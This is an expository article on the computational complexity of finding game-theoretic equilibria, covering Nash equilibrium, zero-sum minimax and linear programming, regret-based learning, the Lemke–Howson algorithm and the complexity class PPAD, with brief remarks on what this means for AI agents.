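# The Computational Complexity of Game-Theoretic Equilibria and What It Means for AI

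## Games, equilibria and hard problems

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The participants, or players, may be people, firms, states or computer programs. A *solution concept* is a rule that picks out, for any such situation, the ways of playing that rational players should or would settle on. Nash equilibrium is the best known of many solution concepts. Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows as they get larger. Applied to games, it measures how much work it takes to get from the description of a game to the play that a solution concept prescribes. Some concepts require very little work, while others, as far as anyone knows, require more than any computer could ever do.

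### Games and Nash equilibrium

A game in *normal form* consists of a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each player, and a table that lists every player's payoff for every combination of actions. The players choose simultaneously. As a running example, suppose two firms must each adopt a technical standard, A or B. They profit only if they adopt the same one, but they prefer different standards. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the firm that chooses the row.

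| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row plays B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and its *support* is the set of actions with positive probability. A pure strategy is a special case that puts all the probability on one action. A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff given the other players' strategies. A player's *regret* is what that player would gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies. If Row plays B and Column plays A, both earn 0. Either could get 2 by switching alone, so each has a regret of 2. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of independent mixed strategies, one per player, in which every player's regret is zero.

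Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave an equivalent condition that is easier to work with: every action in the support of a player's strategy must be a best response. A mixed strategy's expected payoff is the weighted average of its actions' expected payoffs, so putting any probability on an inferior action lowers it.

This condition is enough to find all the equilibria of the example. If Column plays A, Row's only best response is A, and Column's only best response to that is A again. So (A, A) is an equilibrium, with payoffs 2 and 1. By the same reasoning, (B, B) is another, with payoffs 1 and 2. In any other equilibrium both firms must mix, because the only best response to a pure strategy is to match it. A firm will mix only if its two actions earn the same. When Column plays A with probability q, Row earns 2q from A and 1 − q from B, which are equal at q = 1/3. When Row plays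 A with probability p, Column earns p from A and 2(1 − p) from B, which are equal at p = 2/3. So in the third equilibrium Row plays A with probability 2/3, Column plays A with probability 1/3, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3. The firms choose the same standard only four times in nine, and both earn less on average than the less fortunate firm does in either pure equilibrium.

Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no equilibrium in pure strategies, but Nash proved that every finite game has at least one in mixed strategies. The proof uses a rule for adjusting any set of strategies. For each action of each player, the rule calculates the gain from switching to it, counting losses as zero. It then adds that gain to the action's probability and divides by one plus the player's total gain, so that the probabilities again sum to 1. In the example, if both firms start by tossing a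 fair coin, Row's probability of A moves from 0.5 to 0.6 and Column's from 0.5 to 0.4. The rule is a continuous map from the space of strategies to itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that any such map has a fixed point, which here is a set of strategies the rule leaves unchanged. Every gain must be zero at a fixed point. Each player uses at least one action that earns no more than the player's average and so has no gain. If any other action had a gain, the division would lower the first action's probability, and the point would not be fixed. Since no player can gain by switching, the fixed point is an equilibrium.

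The argument proves that an equilibrium exists but does not give a method for finding one. Brouwer's theorem does not guarantee that applying the map repeatedly will lead to a fixed point, and it does not bound how long the search might take.

### Polynomial time, NP and reductions

In *Computing Equilibria*, a survey for readers outside computer science, Roughgarden (2009) uses an example to explain what makes a problem hard. A company has 150 employees, many of whom do not get along. The task is to form a committee of fifteen in which no two members are incompatible, or to show that none exists. There are more than 10¹⁵ possible committees, too many to check one by one.

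A problem with a huge number of possible solutions can still be easy to solve. Suppose 1,000 new doctors must be matched to 1,000 hospitals so that no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. There are more possible matchings than atoms in the known universe, but deferred acceptance, an algorithm from 1962, finds a stable matching in a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of doctors. It runs in *polynomial time*, which means that on every input of length n it stops after at most c·nᵏ steps, for some fixed c and k. Brute-force search for a committee takes exponential time. The difference matters more as computers get faster. Each doubling of speed multiplies the size of problem that a quadratic algorithm can handle by about 1.4, but increases n by only one for an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps.

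A proposed committee is easy to check, however, because it has only 105 pairs of members. *NP* is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time, and *P* is the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time. Nobody has proved whether every problem in NP is also in P, but most computer scientists believe that some are not.

When no one can prove that a problem is hard, the usual evidence is a *reduction*, which consists of a fast procedure for turning instances of one problem into instances of another and a fast procedure for translating the answers back. For example, satisfiability (SAT) reduces to the committee problem. A SAT puzzle is a list of conditions, each offering a few options such as "x is true" or "y is false", and the task is to choose truth values that meet at least one option in every condition. (With three options per condition, the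 puzzle is called 3-SAT.) To turn a puzzle into a committee problem, we create an employee for each option in each condition. Two employees are incompatible if they come from the same condition or if their options contradict each other. We then look for a committee with as many members as there are conditions. Such a committee has one employee from every condition, and its members' options are consistent, so together they solve the puzzle. If no such committee exists, the puzzle has no solution.

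A fast algorithm for the committee problem would therefore also give a fast algorithm for SAT. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved in the early 1970s that every problem in NP reduces to SAT. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, and *NP-complete* if it also belongs to NP. The committee problem is NP-complete, as are thousands of others from science and industry. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give polynomial-time algorithms for all the others.

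These results all concern the worst case. An NP-hard problem can have large families of easy instances, and Roughgarden recommends looking for them systematically instead of stopping at a hardness proof.

### The size of a game

Computer scientists judge an algorithm's running time relative to the length of its input, so the way a game is written down matters. A table for n players with m actions each has mⁿ cells with n payoffs in each, or n·mⁿ numbers in all. The table for the two firms has 8 numbers. If each player has two actions, a table for twenty players has about 21 million numbers, and a table for fifty has more than 10¹⁶.

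An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table may be useless for a game with many players. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, write that many questions about such games are "easy", "but for the wrong reason", because the input is already exponentially long in the number of players. They therefore study *succinct games*, which consist of a short description and two fast procedures. One procedure gives the number of players and actions, and the other computes any player's payoff for any combination of actions. Symmetric games are an old example. If 100 identical players choose between actions A and B, and each player's payoff depends only on its own choice and on how many of the others chose A, 200 numbers describe the whole game, while the full table would have more than 10³².

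Networks offer another way to save space. In *Graphical Models for Game Theory*, Kearns, Littman and Singh (2001) introduced *graphical games*, in which players are points in a network and each player's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours. A salesperson, for instance, may compete only with those in adjoining regions. If no neighbourhood has more than k players (counting the player itself), a game with n players and m actions each can be described with at most about n·mᵏ numbers (*On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games*, 2014). In an example from *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011), agents along a road each choose among three actions, and at most three others affect each agent's payoff. An agent's payoffs then take up at most 81 entries, however long the road. With twenty agents, the normal form would need about 3.5 billion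 entries for each of them.

Other games are best written as trees of moves, such as those of chess or poker, or as programs that compute payoffs on demand. Even a two-player game can be too large for a table if an action, such as a route through a road network, consists of many smaller decisions.

The same question can be easy in one of these formats and hard in another. Given a payoff table, an algorithm can determine in polynomial time whether a game has a pure equilibrium by checking each cell to see whether any player would gain by switching. For graphical games the question is NP-complete, even when each player has at most four neighbours. Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*, report that result and a stronger one about two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If the payoffs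 are given in a table, an algorithm can compute in polynomial time how much each player can secure. If a Boolean circuit (in effect a small program) computes the payoffs instead, the problem is complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. EXP is provably larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for this version.

A compact format can also expose structure that an algorithm can use. When the network of a graphical game is a tree and each player has two actions, an algorithm by Kearns and colleagues finds approximate equilibria in polynomial time by passing small tables between neighbours.

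So a claim that some kind of equilibrium is "easy" or "hard" to compute needs to specify the format of the game. From here on, the format is the table unless otherwise stated.

### Why NP-hardness does not fit

No one has found a polynomial-time algorithm for computing a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game. However, the problem differs from the NP-complete problem of forming the committee, because Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists. There may be no suitable committee, and a correct algorithm has to recognise when that is so.

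Finding a Nash equilibrium is a *total search problem*, meaning that a solution always exists and is easy to check. Checking requires comparing what each action would earn with what the player's current strategy earns. A solution also has to be short enough to write down. Two-player games with rational payoffs always have an equilibrium whose probabilities are fractions of manageable length, but three-player games may not. Nash's paper includes a three-player poker game whose only equilibrium has probabilities involving the square root of 321. For games with three or more players, computer scientists therefore usually look for an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player's regret exceeds a small number ε.

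Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou showed in 1991 why a total search problem is very unlikely to be NP-hard. If the committee problem reduced to finding a Nash equilibrium, one fast procedure would turn the list of employees and their quarrels into a game, and another would turn any equilibrium of that game into either a committee or the answer "none exists". When an office has no suitable committee, the corresponding game still has an equilibrium, because every game does. Anyone given that equilibrium could quickly rebuild the game from the list of quarrels, check that the strategies are in equilibrium, and run the second procedure to get the answer "none exists". The equilibrium would therefore be a short, checkable proof that more than 10¹⁵ possible committees all fail.

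Nobody knows how to give short proofs of that kind in general. The class *coNP* contains the problems in which a "no" has a short proof, just as a "yes" has one in NP. Since every problem in NP reduces to the committee problem, the imagined reduction would give them all short proofs of "no", and NP would equal coNP. Complexity theorists doubt this about as strongly as they doubt that P equals NP. The converse also holds. Lecture slides from the University of Oxford, *Search problems, and total search problems* (2022), give a short proof that an NP-complete total search problem exists if and only if NP equals coNP.

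Unless NP equals coNP, the argument rules out the standard way of proving such problems hard, which is to show that they are NP-hard. Finding an equilibrium may still be hard, as factoring a large integer appears to be. Factoring is also a total search problem, since every such integer has prime factors that can be checked by multiplying, and no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it on ordinary computers. In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou describe the alternative, which is to group total problems by the kind of argument that guarantees a solution. The problem of finding a Nash equilibrium is in a class called PPAD. NP-hardness is possible again if one asks for an equilibrium with some extra property, such as a high payoff for both players, because such an equilibrium may not exist.

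### Why AI researchers took up the question

According to Roughgarden, computer scientists first wanted to compute equilibria in order to build programs that play games such as chess. Later applications included robots that share a workspace and software that bids in online auctions. The designer of such a program has to decide what it should do when its results depend on what others do, and a solution concept is one answer. But a program can follow the instruction "play your part of a Nash equilibrium" only if some algorithm can turn the description of the game into probabilities for its actions in the time available.

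By the 1990s this was a recognised obstacle. In *Representations and Solutions for Game-Theoretic Problems* (*Artificial Intelligence*, 1997), Koller and Pfeffer wrote that game theory was often the best tool for analysing systems of interacting agents, human or artificial, but that the standard computational techniques could not cope with realistic games. Kearns and colleagues invented graphical games for the same reason, arguing that game theory would not scale to large systems of agents without compact descriptions and algorithms that exploit them. Nash had already remarked, after solving the three-player poker game by hand, that analysing anything much more complex might be feasible only with approximate computational methods.

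Even with a fast algorithm, a designer would still face the problem that programs can choose different equilibria. Suppose each of the two firms hands its decision to a program that computes a Nash equilibrium and picks the one its owner likes best. Row's program plays A, Column's plays B, and both firms earn nothing.

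## Minimax strategies in two-player zero-sum games

A mismatch of this kind cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game such as chess or two-player poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A player in such a game can compute an equilibrium strategy quickly and use it safely whatever the opponent does.

### Value and exploitability

In the following game, each number is the amount that Column pays Row.

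| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | −1 |
| **Bottom** | −2 | 1 |

Suppose Row must announce a strategy before Column chooses. If Row announces Top, Column plays Right and Row loses 1. If Row announces Bottom, Column plays Left and Row loses 2. Row does better by announcing a mixed strategy. When Row plays Top with probability p, Row's expected payoff is 5p − 2 against Left and 1 − 2p against Right, and Column will choose whichever is lower. The first expression rises with p and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they meet, at p = 3/7. Row's expected payoff is then 1/7 against either Left or Right.

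A *maximin strategy* maximizes a player's worst-case expected payoff. Row's is (3/7, 4/7). If Column plays Left with probability q, Row expects 4q − 1 from Top and 1 − 3q from Bottom. The higher of these is lowest at q = 2/7, where both equal 1/7. So Row can guarantee an expected payoff of at least 1/7, and Column can hold it to at most 1/7 by playing (2/7, 5/7).

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two guarantees coincide in every finite two-player zero-sum game. If u(x, y) is Row's expected payoff when Row plays the mixed strategy x and Column plays y, the *minimax theorem* states that

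max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y)).

This common number is the *value* of the game. On the left-hand side, Row commits first and Column responds, while on the right-hand side Column commits first. Having to reveal a mixed strategy in advance therefore does not put a player at a disadvantage, as long as the opponent does not see the outcome of the randomisation.

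The *exploitability* of a strategy is the amount that a best-responding opponent wins beyond the value of the game, so the exploitability of a maximin strategy is 0. If Row tosses a fair coin, Column responds with Right and Row expects 0, so the exploitability is 1/7. Always playing Top has an exploitability of 8/7.

For any strategies x for Row and y for Column, the two exploitabilities have the same sum as the two regrets. That sum is what Row could earn with a best response to y, minus what x earns against Column's best response. Neither a regret nor an exploitability can be negative, so a pair is a Nash equilibrium exactly when neither strategy is exploitable. The players therefore do not need to coordinate, because any maximin strategy for Row forms an equilibrium with any maximin strategy for Column. Every equilibrium gives Row the same expected payoff, called the value.

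The equilibria also form a convex set, so any weighted average of two equilibria is another equilibrium. The standards game lacks this property. In the equal average of its two pure equilibria, both firms toss a fair coin, and Row could gain by switching to A.

A maximin strategy's guarantee holds even if the opponent is irrational or has computed nothing. However, the strategy may fail to exploit a weak opponent. If Column always played Left, Row could earn 3 per game by playing Top, but the maximin strategy (3/7, 4/7) would still earn only 1/7.

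### The linear program

Row can find a maximin strategy by solving a *linear program*, the problem of maximising or minimising a linear expression subject to linear constraints. The variables are Row's probabilities x₁ and x₂ and the guaranteed payoff v, which Row maximises. One constraint for each column is enough to guarantee v, because Column always has a pure best response. Column's program has one constraint for each row.

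| Row's program | Column's program |
|---|---|
| maximise v | minimise w |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ v | 3y₁ − y₂ ≤ w |
| −x₁ + x₂ ≥ v | −2y₁ + y₂ ≤ w |
| x₁ + x₂ = 1; x₁, x₂ ≥ 0 | y₁ + y₂ = 1; y₁, y₂ ≥ 0 |

Column's solution proves that Row cannot do better than 1/7. If we multiply Row's first constraint by 2/7 and the second by 5/7 and add them, the left-hand side is (x₁ + x₂)/7, which equals 1/7 for every strategy of Row's, and the right-hand side is v. So v is at most 1/7. The two programs are *duals* of each other, and by the duality theorem of linear programming, such a pair always has the same optimal value. *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2018) derives the minimax theorem from the duality theorem. Since algorithms can solve linear programs in polynomial time, they can also find an equilibrium of a zero-sum game in time polynomial in the size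 of its payoff table.

Almost any linear program can also be turned into a zero-sum game. Roughgarden recounts that when George Dantzig, a founder of linear programming, described the subject to von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann immediately conjectured that it was equivalent to the theory of zero-sum games. Dantzig then found a way to do the conversion. A solution to a program and a solution to its dual are both optimal if they satisfy their constraints and reach the same objective value. Dantzig wrote these conditions as a single list of inequalities and used their coefficients as the payoffs of a symmetric game, whose value is zero. The game has an action for each variable of the two programs, plus one extra action. If an optimal strategy plays the extra action with positive probability, dividing the other probabilities by that probability gives optimal solutions to both programs.

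The construction can fail if the extra action has probability zero. Dantzig relied on Farkas' lemma for that case, but the lemma is equivalent to the duality theorem, as *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) explains. Ilan Adler's *The Equivalence of Linear Programs and Zero-Sum Games* (2013) resolved this case. Solving zero-sum games exactly and solving general linear programs are therefore equally hard.

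### Learning to play

Players can also approach an equilibrium through repeated play, without solving a linear program. George Brown proposed the first such method, *fictitious play*, in 1949. In each round, each player chooses a best response to the mixture of actions the opponent has played so far.

Suppose that in the example Row starts with Top and Column with Left. Row plays Top through round 4, by which time Column has played Right three times, and then switches to Bottom. Column plays Right from round 2 to round 10 and then returns to Left, and Row returns to Top in round 14. Neither player ever settles on one action or plays a mixed strategy, but the share of rounds in which Row has played Top tends to 3/7, and the share in which Column has played Left tends to 2/7.

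Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average payoffs under fictitious play converge to the value in every two-player zero-sum game. Her bound on the number of rounds needed was exponential in the number of actions. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that a polynomial number would be enough, but Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan refuted this in 2014 for the case where an adversary breaks the players' ties.

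Fictitious play ignores an action completely if it is even slightly worse than the best one. *Multiplicative weights* makes the choice more gradual. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, each player follows these steps:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, play each action with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After seeing the opponent's mixed strategy, calculate the payoff r that each action would have earned against it, and multiply that action's weight by (1 + η)ʳ, where η is a small positive number.

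The standard measure of a method for repeated play is its *external regret*, which is the total that the best single action would have earned over all the rounds minus the player's expected total. (Swap regret, a more demanding measure, is important for correlated equilibrium.) Multiplicative weights keeps external regret low against any opponent, including one that knows the method.

To see why, let G be the player's total expected payoff over T rounds, B the total for the best single action, and n the number of actions. A round in which the player expects a payoff of g multiplies the sum of the weights by at most 1 + ηg, which is no more than e^(ηg). The sum starts at n, so it ends at no more than n·e^(ηG). The best action's weight alone ends at (1 + η)^B, which cannot exceed the sum. Taking logarithms gives

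B·ln(1 + η) ≤ ln n + ηG.

Since ln(1 + η) is at least η − η²/2, and B is at most T, it follows that B − G ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/2. Setting η to √(2 ln n / T) makes the average regret per round at most √(2 ln n / T), which tends to zero as T grows.

When both players have low average regret, their *average* strategies are nearly unexploitable. Let x̂ and ŷ be the averages of the mixed strategies that Row and Column used over the T rounds, let ū be Row's average payoff, and suppose that each player's average regret is at most δ. Row's best single action would have earned as much on average over the rounds as it earns against ŷ, because expected payoffs are linear in Column's probabilities. The two regret bounds therefore give

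ū ≥ (max over x of u(x, ŷ)) − δ and ū ≤ (min over y of u(x̂, y)) + δ.

Subtracting one from the other shows that the maximum exceeds the minimum by at most 2δ. This difference is the sum of the two exploitabilities, so neither average strategy is exploitable by more than 2δ. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the argument also proves the minimax theorem without linear programming.

If the player with more actions has n of them, 8 ln n / ε² rounds are enough to reduce total exploitability to ε. Roughgarden gives the same growth rate, on the order of log n / ε². With 1,000 actions per player and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 553,000 rounds. A million actions would only double that number, but reducing ε to 0.001 would multiply it by 100. Learning therefore suits very large games where a good approximation is enough, while linear programming is better when a player needs an exact answer. Poker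 researchers use a version of learning called counterfactual regret minimization, which calculates regret separately at each decision point in the game tree.

### More than two players

Nash equilibria remain easy to compute in some games with many players. In a *polymatrix game*, the players are points in a network, and each pair of neighbours plays a two-player game. A player chooses one action, uses it against every neighbour, and receives the sum of the resulting payoffs. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) describes the case where each two-player game is zero-sum as a network of competitors. Yang Cai, Ozan Candogan, Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou showed in 2016 that a linear program finds a Nash equilibrium of any polymatrix game in which all the players' payoffs always sum to zero.

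The linear program chooses a mixed strategy for every player i and a number wᵢ at least as large as the payoff from each of i's actions against the neighbours' strategies. It then minimises the sum of the wᵢ. These constraints are linear because a player's payoff is a sum of terms that each involve only one neighbour's probabilities. Each wᵢ is at least player i's payoff, and the players' payoffs sum to zero, so the sum of the wᵢ cannot be negative. It can reach zero exactly when no player could gain by changing strategy. Nash's theorem guarantees that such strategies exist, so the minimum is zero and the strategies that attain it form an equilibrium.

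If each of N players has an average regret of at most δ, their average strategies still form an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than Nδ by deviating. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* (2023) shows that computing an equilibrium remains tractable in games that move through a series of states, provided a single player controls the transition out of each state.

However, the equilibria no longer have a common value. Suppose a debtor who owes 1 can pay either of two creditors, and the creditors have no choices to make. The debtor's dealings with each creditor are zero-sum, and the debtor loses 1 either way, so both choices are equilibria. Each creditor receives 1 in one equilibrium and nothing in the other, and cannot guarantee itself more than nothing.

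Without the zero-sum condition, finding a Nash equilibrium of a polymatrix game becomes hard. *Path Polymatrix Games are PPAD-hard* (2020) proves this even for networks in which the players form a single line. A PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, including finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game.

The pairwise structure is just as important. Roughgarden points out that any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a dummy player with only one action and a payoff equal to minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. In the standards game, the dummy would lose 3 whenever the firms chose the same standard and nothing otherwise. The firms' incentives do not change, so the new game has the same equilibria as the old one. An algorithm that could solve every three-player zero-sum game would therefore solve every two-player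 game. Zero-sum games between two teams raise other difficulties when teammates must randomise independently.

### Games that are almost zero-sum

Two-player games can also differ from zero-sum games to varying degrees, which can be measured by rank. The *rank* of a two-player game is the rank of the matrix formed by adding the two payoff tables cell by cell. In a zero-sum game every sum is zero, so the rank is 0. In a rank-1 game, the sum in row i and column j is aᵢbⱼ, the product of a number for the row and a number for the column. The standards game has rank 2. Ravi Kannan and Thorsten Theobald introduced this classification. For any fixed rank, their algorithm finds an ε-approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the input length and 1/ε.

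*Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games* (Adsul, Garg and colleagues, 2018) shows how to find an exact equilibrium in polynomial time when the sum of the two players' payoff matrices has rank 1. One of its examples is a trade between a seller, who chooses a quality aᵢ, and a buyer, who chooses a quantity bⱼ. The price is a pure transfer between them, and the gains from trade equal aᵢbⱼ in suitable units.

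The algorithm starts by guessing the seller's average quality, λ. It replaces the gains aᵢbⱼ in the buyer's payoff with λbⱼ, which depends only on the buyer's own choice. Subtracting λbⱼ from the seller's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing the seller's incentives, because the seller cannot influence bⱼ. A linear program solves this new game. If the seller's average quality in the solution equals λ, the solution is also an equilibrium of the original game. If it is higher, the algorithm raises λ, and if it is lower, the algorithm reduces λ. The solutions for different values of λ form a connected path, so repeatedly halving the range of guesses closes in on a λ that matches the seller's average quality.

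Rank-1 games do not have the other convenient properties of zero-sum games. Adsul and colleagues construct examples with exponentially many separate equilibria. Their method does not extend to rank 2 because each guess would produce a rank-1 game instead of a zero-sum one. That game could have several disconnected equilibria, so the search could narrow to a range that contains no solution.

*Constant Rank Bimatrix Games are PPAD-hard* (Ruta Mehta, 2014) proved that finding an exact equilibrium of a bimatrix game is PPAD-hard for rank 3 and above. This was surprising because Kannan and Theobald's algorithm already approximated equilibria of fixed-rank games efficiently, while in earlier hardness results for games and markets, finding a close approximation was also hard. For games of fixed rank, the problem is hard only when the permitted error is exponentially small.

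Games of rank 2 also appear to be hard, although the proof is unpublished. Xi Chen, Anthi Orfanou, Dimitris Paparas and Mihalis Yannakakis wrote it up in a 2016 manuscript, and in 2018 Adsul and colleagues still described the result only as a claim. In *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026), Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, who obtained the manuscript from its authors, treat the result as established and base a hardness proof of their own on it. If the result is correct, rank 1 is the highest rank at which games can be solved exactly in polynomial time, unless every problem in PPAD can also be solved in polynomial time.

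## Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game

Linear programming cannot solve two-player games in general. Most of the conditions for an equilibrium are linear, because an action's expected payoff is a weighted sum of the opponent's probabilities. The exception is Nash's condition that every action either has probability zero or is a best response. Once one of these two options is chosen for each action, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and an algorithm can solve them in polynomial time. The difficulty is that the number of possible combinations of choices grows exponentially with the number of actions.

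### Searching through supports

The following game is an example from von Stengel's *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (2021).

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Middle** | 2, 2 | 5, 4 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 3 | 6, 0 |

Suppose Row mixes Middle and Bottom, and Column mixes Left and Right. As in the standards game, the actions that a player mixes must have the same expected payoff, so each player's payoffs determine the other player's probabilities. For Row, 2q + 5(1 − q) = 6(1 − q), where q is the probability that Column plays Left, so q = 1/3. For Column, the payoffs are equal when Row plays Middle with probability 3/5. Middle and Bottom then each give Row 4, more than the 3 from Top, so this is an equilibrium.

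Other supports fail. If Row mixes Top and Bottom, Column must play each strategy with probability 1/2 to make Top and Bottom equally good for Row, but Middle then gives Row a payoff of 3.5, compared with 3 for Top or Bottom. Row would also have to play Top with probability 3/2 to make Column indifferent, which is impossible.

*Support enumeration* repeats this test for every pair of supports. It solves the equations, then checks that no probability is negative and that no action outside a support earns more than those inside it. In a *nondegenerate* game, where no mixed strategy has more pure best responses than actions in its support, the algorithm only needs to test supports of equal size. Almost all payoff tables are nondegenerate. Even so, a game with n actions per player has about 4ⁿ pairs to test. There are 184,755 pairs for ten actions, about 138 billion for twenty and about 10²⁹ for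 fifty.

### The Lemke–Howson algorithm

In 1964 Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published an algorithm that follows a path to an equilibrium instead of testing supports one by one. It gives each action a label. In the standards game from the first section, the labels are RA and RB for Row's two actions and CA and CB for Column's. A player's strategy has the labels of the player's own actions that it doesn't use and of the opponent's actions that are best responses to it. Two strategies, one for each player, form an equilibrium exactly when they have all four labels together, because every action is then either unused or a best response.

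| Row's strategy | Labels | Column's strategy | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | RA, RB | Nothing | CA, CB |
| A | RB, CA | A | CB, RA |
| B | RA, CB | B | CA, RB |
| A with probability 2/3 | CA, CB | A with probability 1/3 | RA, RB |

The first line is an artificial starting point at which neither player plays anything. It has all the labels but is not a real equilibrium. The other lines list the strategies with two labels, called *corners*. A strategy that lies between two corners has only the label that they share. The algorithm works as follows:

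1. Start at the artificial point and choose one label to drop.
2. Move the strategy that has this label away from it, keeping all its other labels, until it reaches the next corner and picks up a new label.
3. If the new label is the one dropped at the start, stop.
4. Otherwise, the other player's strategy already has the new label. Drop it there and return to step 2.

Suppose the algorithm drops RA. Row moves from nothing to A, keeping RB, and picks up CA because Column's best response to A is A. Column's strategy also has CA, so Column drops it and moves from nothing to A, keeping CB. This picks up RA, the label dropped at the start, so the algorithm stops at the equilibrium (A, A). Dropping CA first leads to the same equilibrium, while dropping RB or CB leads to (B, B).

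A computer carries out these moves by *pivoting*, the basic operation of the simplex method for linear programming. It temporarily replaces each player's probabilities with weights that need not sum to 1, and requires that no opposing action earn more than 1 against them. With Row's weights written as x and Column's as y, the standards game becomes four equations:

- x_A + s_CA = 1
- 2x_B + s_CB = 1
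- 2y_A + s_RA = 1
- y_B + s_RB = 1

Each s is the amount by which an action's payoff falls short of 1, and no variable may be negative. A label is present when either the action's weight or its shortfall is zero. To drop RA, the algorithm raises x_A from 0 to 1, when s_CA reaches zero. It then raises y_A to 1/2, when s_RA reaches zero, and stops. Rescaling each player's weights to sum to 1 gives (A, A) again. In larger games, raising one variable usually changes several others. The algorithm raises it until the first of the others reaches zero, then rewrites the equations around the new set of nonzero variables.

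The algorithm can also start from an equilibrium. From (A, A), dropping RB raises x_B to 1/2, where s_CB reaches zero, and then raises y_B to 1, where s_RB reaches zero. The weights are now (1, 1/2) for Row and (1/2, 1) for Column. After rescaling, Row plays A with probability 2/3 and Column plays A with probability 1/3, which is the mixed equilibrium.

### Why the number of equilibria is odd

After its first step, the algorithm never has to choose which way to go. Suppose RB is the label that may be missing. At a pair of corners that lacks RB, exactly one label appears twice. Either player can drop its copy, so there are two ways to leave, and the algorithm takes the one it didn't arrive by. A pair with all the labels has only one way to leave, by dropping RB. These pairs therefore form separate paths and cycles. A path cannot return to a pair it has already visited, because that pair would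 need an extra way to leave. Since there are finitely many pairs, the path from the artificial point must end at another pair with all the labels, and that pair is an equilibrium.

Every path has two ends, so the number of ends is even. One of them is the artificial point and the rest are the equilibria, so every nondegenerate two-player game has an odd number of equilibria. In the standards game with RB missing, one path joins the artificial point to (B, B) and another joins (A, A) to the mixed equilibrium. The argument also proves, without using Brouwer's theorem, that an equilibrium exists. Degenerate games can have infinitely many equilibria, but the algorithm still finds one if it breaks ties as if the payoffs had been changed very slightly.

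The algorithm may not find every equilibrium, even if we restart it from each one it finds and drop different labels. Von Stengel describes a game by Robert Wilson with three actions per player and three equilibria. In this game, every path from the artificial point leads to the same equilibrium, and the other two are connected only to each other.

### End-of-Line and PPAD

The same reasoning applies to any problem in which a solution lies at the end of a path. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou used it to define a class of problems. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) defines the class using a problem called *End-of-Line*. Its input is two Boolean circuits, S for successor and P for predecessor, each of which maps one n-bit string to another. There is an arrow from v to w when S(v) = w and P(w) = v. The all-zeros string has an arrow leaving it but none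 entering. The task is to find any other string at the end of a path.

A solution must exist, because each string has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the path from the all-zeros string has to end. Checking a solution takes only a few runs of S and P. However, for n = 100 there are more than 10³⁰ strings, and a path may pass through a large share of them. *PPAD*, short for "polynomial parity argument on a directed graph", is the class of total search problems that reduce to End-of-Line in polynomial time.

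Finding a Nash equilibrium of a nondegenerate two-player game belongs to PPAD because of the Lemke–Howson paths. A bit string can record which variables are zero at a pair of corners, and a circuit can calculate the neighbouring pairs by pivoting. The circuit must also determine which neighbour comes next and which came before, even if it starts in the middle of a path, and it can do this with a rule that Lloyd Shapley gave in 1974.

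Shapley's rule gives a sign to a pair of corners. It takes the coefficients of the constraints that hold with equality there, arranges them in the order of their labels, and uses the sign of the determinant. In three dimensions, this sign shows whether the faces labelled 1, 2 and 3 appear clockwise or anticlockwise around a corner. The two ends of a path have opposite signs, and the determinant at each point in between shows which direction leads to the positive end. The sign at an equilibrium is its *index*. By convention, the artificial point has index −1, so in the standards game both pure equilibria have index +1 and the mixed one has index −1. In every nondegenerate two-player game, the indices of the equilibria sum to +1.

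### More players: Sperner's lemma

With three or more players, payoffs involve products of several players' probabilities, so pivoting on linear equations no longer works. A path argument about colourings shows that finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is still in PPAD.

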